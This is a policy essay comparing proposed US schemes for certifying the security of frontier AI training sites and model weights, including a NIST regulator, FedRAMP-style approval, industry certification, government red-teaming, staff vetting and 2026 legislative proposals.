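Mitch and colleagues describe three possible schemes for AI. In the strictest, Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, part of NIST, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would make the major decisions.

Suppose an AI company rents the imaginary Example campus to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company reports the run to the regulator, which assigns a tier based on the number of operations. Runs above 10²⁶ operations might go in the top tier, and runs below 10²³ in the bottom one.

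The company then writes a security plan, which must include a fixed list of controls, roughly at RAND's SL3, and explain how the company will achieve certain results, such as keeping foreign states away from the weights. The scheme combines fixed tiers with individual review, because a published threshold sets the tier and officials then decide whether each top-tier plan is good enough.

Government inspectors would visit the campus, interview staff and compare what they find with the plan. Testers from the National Security Agency (NSA) or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would try to break in. The company would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the law would protect employees who report violations. Mitch and colleagues give no budget, but presumably taxpayers would pay for the inspectors and testers, and the company would pay for its own defences.

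If inspectors find a critical failure, the company might get 30 days to fix it. After that, fines could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. A younger company might spend $1 billion on AI but have only $50 million in revenue, so its fines would be capped at $1 million. Fines would do little to deter such a company, so the regulator's power to halt training matters more.

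Computing is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it goes out of date as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed for a given performance every eight months, in two years a company could match the Example model with an eighth of the computing, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put the new model in the middle tier, where companies don't have to prepare for state attackers. The board could lower the threshold, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

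As under the EU code, the result also belongs to the AI company and not to the campus, so the landlord gets no certificate.

### Approval to sell to the government

The second scheme builds on FedRAMP, which approves cloud services at a low, moderate or high level, according to the harm a breach would do. An accredited outside assessor tests each service against its level's requirements. Once a service is authorised, other agencies can reuse the security evidence instead of starting again. The company must keep scanning for flaws and fixing them, and can lose the authorisation if it doesn't.

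FedRAMP has struggled to keep up with demand. According to Mitch and colleagues, delays led some agencies to use cloud services that had no authorisation. In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, began an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, which aims to replace much of the paperwork with automated checks. Such checks could suit a training site that changes every week. For example, software could confirm every hour that the limit on outgoing data is still in place, but it couldn't detect whether someone had bribed a guard.

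Under the RAND proposal, the White House budget office would extend this system to AI developers, and federal purchasing rules would make it a condition of sale. GSA would choose the level based on how an agency plans to use the model and what data it will process.

| Level | Examples of government data | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Personnel records | SL1 to SL3 |
| **Moderate** | Law enforcement and critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
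| **High** | Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

Suppose a federal agency wants to use the Example model to help with hiring. GSA sets the level at low. The AI company chooses and presumably pays an accredited assessor, then submits a security plan. If GSA is satisfied, it grants an authorisation for a fixed period, such as two years. A company that later fails to fix a serious problem could lose its authorisation or the right to take on new federal work. It could still train models and sell them to customers outside the federal government.

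The low level is too broad to help a buyer much, because it runs from sites that stop only amateurs to sites that stop criminal gangs. The high level is so narrow that, if no company can reach SL5 yet, no agency could use a frontier model on secret data under these rules.

Setting the level by the agency's data also causes trouble when a second agency wants the same model. If an intelligence service later wants the Example model, the required level rises to high. The company could move the weights to a better site, but it couldn't undo theft or sabotage that happened during training. An AI company that hopes to sell to intelligence agencies would therefore have to build to the high level from the start, before it knows whether they will buy.

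The proposal would at least close a gap. Federal agencies already use models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can sell to the government this way without applying all of the cloud services' controls where they develop the models. A FedRAMP authorisation for the cloud service therefore doesn't show that the training site is secure.

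### An industry body

In the third scheme, AI companies set up a consortium to certify one another. Its committees write the standard, accredit auditors, review the results and settle disputes. Government officials may attend but can't vote. All members have to meet the same standard, with some flexibility on the hardest controls, so nobody assigns a tier.

The company at the Example campus would join the consortium, register its model and undergo an outside audit. A committee would then decide whether to certify the company, and would publish its decision. Members would presumably pay for the audits and the consortium. A company that doesn't fix its failings could lose its certificate, and the consortium could publish the reasons. The company might then lose customers, but a company could avoid the process by never joining.

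The companies know the technology best, so they could update the standard quickly and avoid expensive controls that achieve little. But the committee members who review the Example audit may work for the company's competitors. They would learn where its defences are weak, and they might go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment. Reviewers who neither work for nor own shares in any member company would be better.

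Mitch and colleagues argue that even industry-led schemes rely on government powers for enforcement, and cite electricity and payment cards as examples. The electricity example is convincing, but the payment card example is less so, because elsewhere they describe that industry as enforcing its own standards. Card companies can do this because most shops need to accept cards. A consortium of AI developers has no similar leverage over a developer that refuses to join, but chipmakers, cloud companies and insurers might, so the consortium would be stronger with them as members.

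### RAND's ratings and the voluntary option

The fourth option is to have no compliance scheme and rely on cooperation between companies and the government. Mitch and colleagues rate all four:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulator created by Congress** | High | High | Low |
| **Approval for federal use** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
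| **Industry certification** | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| **Voluntary cooperation** | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements that depend on how well each scheme is run. A regulator with too few experts could easily do worse than a serious industry body. The industry rating is also inconsistent, since the burden of certification is rated moderate in the detailed comparison but light in the summary.

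The options can also be combined, as in electricity, where the industry body writes the standards and the government approves them and makes them mandatory. An AI version of this looks more promising than a purely government or purely industry scheme, because it would draw on the companies' knowledge without letting them opt out.

Voluntary cooperation alone looks weak. Nevo's 2025 essay for IFP, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal gangs or insiders. Companies may have raised their targets since then, but the example shows that a company can choose security far too weak for the danger it describes.

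Some kinds of cooperation would help under any of the schemes. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, and found no detailed standard for several of them, including honeypots, monitoring of how people use the weights, and practice attempts to smuggle the weights out. They want NIST to fill these gaps, with pilot projects for the newest techniques. They also recommend a single federal contact for AI companies, because interviewees found the number of agencies confusing.

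### What only the government can supply

A private assessor can check locks and software but can't find out which companies a foreign intelligence service plans to attack. Feith told Congress in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that much of America's most sensitive technology has moved from government laboratories into private companies, including AI companies and data centres, and that counterintelligence should follow it there. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* also argues that government intelligence and cybersecurity expertise could help AI companies protect their models.

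An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical warnings that companies can get elsewhere, and too few intelligence assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. A company deciding between SL3 and SL5 needs to know whether a leading state considers it a priority target. The government could provide this information by giving a few employees security clearances, or by removing the sensitive sources from a report and sharing the rest. The second method is often more useful, because a cleared employee who can't tell colleagues why they need a new wall may have trouble getting it built.

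IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the NSA extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and to data centres that hold frontier weights. Participation would be voluntary, and the NSA would help detect and analyse threats.

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help companies vet their staff:

- **Full security clearance.** This is the most thorough check, with continuous monitoring afterwards, but only US citizens qualify.
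- **Partial background check.** Officials would look for particular risks, such as links to foreign intelligence, and leave the hiring decision to the company. This might cover foreign employees but would need new legal authority.
- **Database screening.** The company would submit names and get back a pass or fail. This is quick but depends on the person already being in a database.

The partial check seems the best fit because many technical staff at AI companies aren't US citizens. People would still need a way to appeal, since old or incomplete records can make an innocent person look like a risk. The agency that handles clearances already has a backlog.

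A presidential memorandum from June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. A ban would be simpler than vetting, but it would exclude a large share of the people who build the models and do nothing about disloyal Americans.

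The government also has the most capable mock attackers. Some of its testers use classified intelligence to copy the methods of particular states, and they can spend longer on a test. CISA once spent eight months testing a federal agency's defences, whereas Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months. These teams are scarce, though, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025.

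Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to lead attack exercises on strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use zero-days, break-ins and social engineering, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Ruling out a 20% chance of success would require 14 failed attacks in a row, or three and a half years of quarterly exercises. An exercise as long as CISA's wouldn't fit into a quarter, so a mix of frequent short exercises and an occasional long one would be more realistic. Nevo doesn't explain what legal authority would allow the CIA, which mainly works abroad, to attack a site in the United States.

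AI companies may be reluctant to let these testers in. A team that breaks in could see trade secrets and would know how to break in again. Under the first RAND scheme, its findings would also go straight to the regulator. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, in which the company's defenders work openly with the attackers. These would build trust and train the defenders, but certification would still require a test that the site could fail.

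### A site owned by the government

Nevo also proposes that the government build its own SL5 data centre. The Defense and Energy departments would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models. A full-scale site costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The government would own it, and public-private partnerships would operate it, as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories.

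The aim is to have the option of SL5 ready in case the country suddenly needs it. Until then, AI companies could carry on as usual. A pilot site could also securely house a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training. IAPS also recommends a small pilot for running models securely, to find out what advanced security costs and whether it works.

A government site would settle who pays for defences that no company would buy for itself. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If that is right, it is fair for taxpayers to cover at least part of the cost.

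The government would then be certifying its own building. The government has a strong interest in keeping the weights safe, but the officials who had spent tens of billions of dollars on the site would also be under pressure to declare it ready. A different department should therefore inspect it. The government would also have to decide which companies may use the site, and that decision could be worth a great deal to them.

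### Proposals from the second half of 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in November 2026 without a named author, proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies publish rules within six months that set hazard levels and safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, much as they do at large banks, and would have full access to facilities and models to check that the rules were followed.

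Six months looks too short. NIST's overlay for scientific computers took about two years, and here several agencies would have to agree. The resident examiners are a better idea, because they could see a training site change from week to week instead of relying on an old inspection. But examiners who spend years at one company may come to share its view of what is reasonable, so the government should rotate them.

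The framework would also make military AI suppliers liable for harm if they knowingly conceal serious risks or misrepresent their systems' safety. A supplier could therefore be liable for harm if it made a false statement in its security plan, even if no inspector noticed it.

Congress is considering something similar to RAND's first scheme. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills, one still a discussion draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. That may be early enough to prevent misuse by customers, but a thief can copy the weights during training, months before the developer applies for approval.

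The FRONTIER Act relies more on private assessors. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an AI company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. In the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, licensed private organisations would assess the very largest developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers storing a model as well as using it, so an assessor could treat badly guarded weights as a risk in itself. But its definition of an assessment lists the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, and doesn't mention inspecting its data centres.

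Other proposals are less detailed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate in September asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop frontier models.

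The administration already has an unpublished framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers and who may see it. Secret requirements would be even harder to apply to data centres, because architects would have to design to them.

### Finding assessors and keeping them independent

In early December 2026 a White House task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers may be able to sign a contract in four weeks, but that is too little time to train new auditors. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had warned in a review of one proposed set of AI rules that a system of certified assessors didn't yet exist and would take years to build.

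Few assessors would be needed. If 30 training sites each required a team of ten for six weeks a year, the work would occupy about 40 assessors full time. At $500,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year. A House draft from June 2026 would give the Commerce Department's AI centre $100 million a year for three years, plus licence fees from private assessors. It would also let the centre pay technical experts more than usual (ArcaMax). Money doesn't look like the main obstacle, although the centre would have many other tasks.

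Qualified assessors would be hard to find because few people understand both AI clusters and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and most of them probably work for AI companies or the government. A former employee of an AI company may go easy on old colleagues or hope to be hired back. A scheme could bar assessors from inspecting a recent employer and from joining a company soon after certifying it. These rules would shrink the pool further, so it would help to start training new assessors before any certificates are due.

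Good assessors may also hesitate to join a scheme that might not last. The House draft would end the centre's authority after three years. If a site got a two-year certificate one year after the law passed, it would need to renew just as that authority ran out. The chemical plant programme also ended when its authority expired.

Payment creates another conflict of interest. In RAND's second scheme, the AI company chooses its own assessor, so a strict assessor could lose business to a lenient one. The pressure to be lenient would be unusually strong in this market because it has few customers. If five companies ran most of the training sites, an assessor that upset one of them could lose a fifth of its potential work. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by choosing the assessor for each site and paying it from a fund that all the companies pay into.

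Government inspectors have conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department, which would house the regulator under the first RAND scheme and all three bills, must also promote American business. Other departments want to buy the models and may not welcome a decision that delays them. The board in the RAND scheme could help if the president can't easily dismiss its members.

Whoever does the inspections, the certifier should test the assessors as well as the sites. With a site manager's agreement, it could plant a few harmless weaknesses, such as an unlocked cabinet or an old password that still works, and count how many the assessors find.
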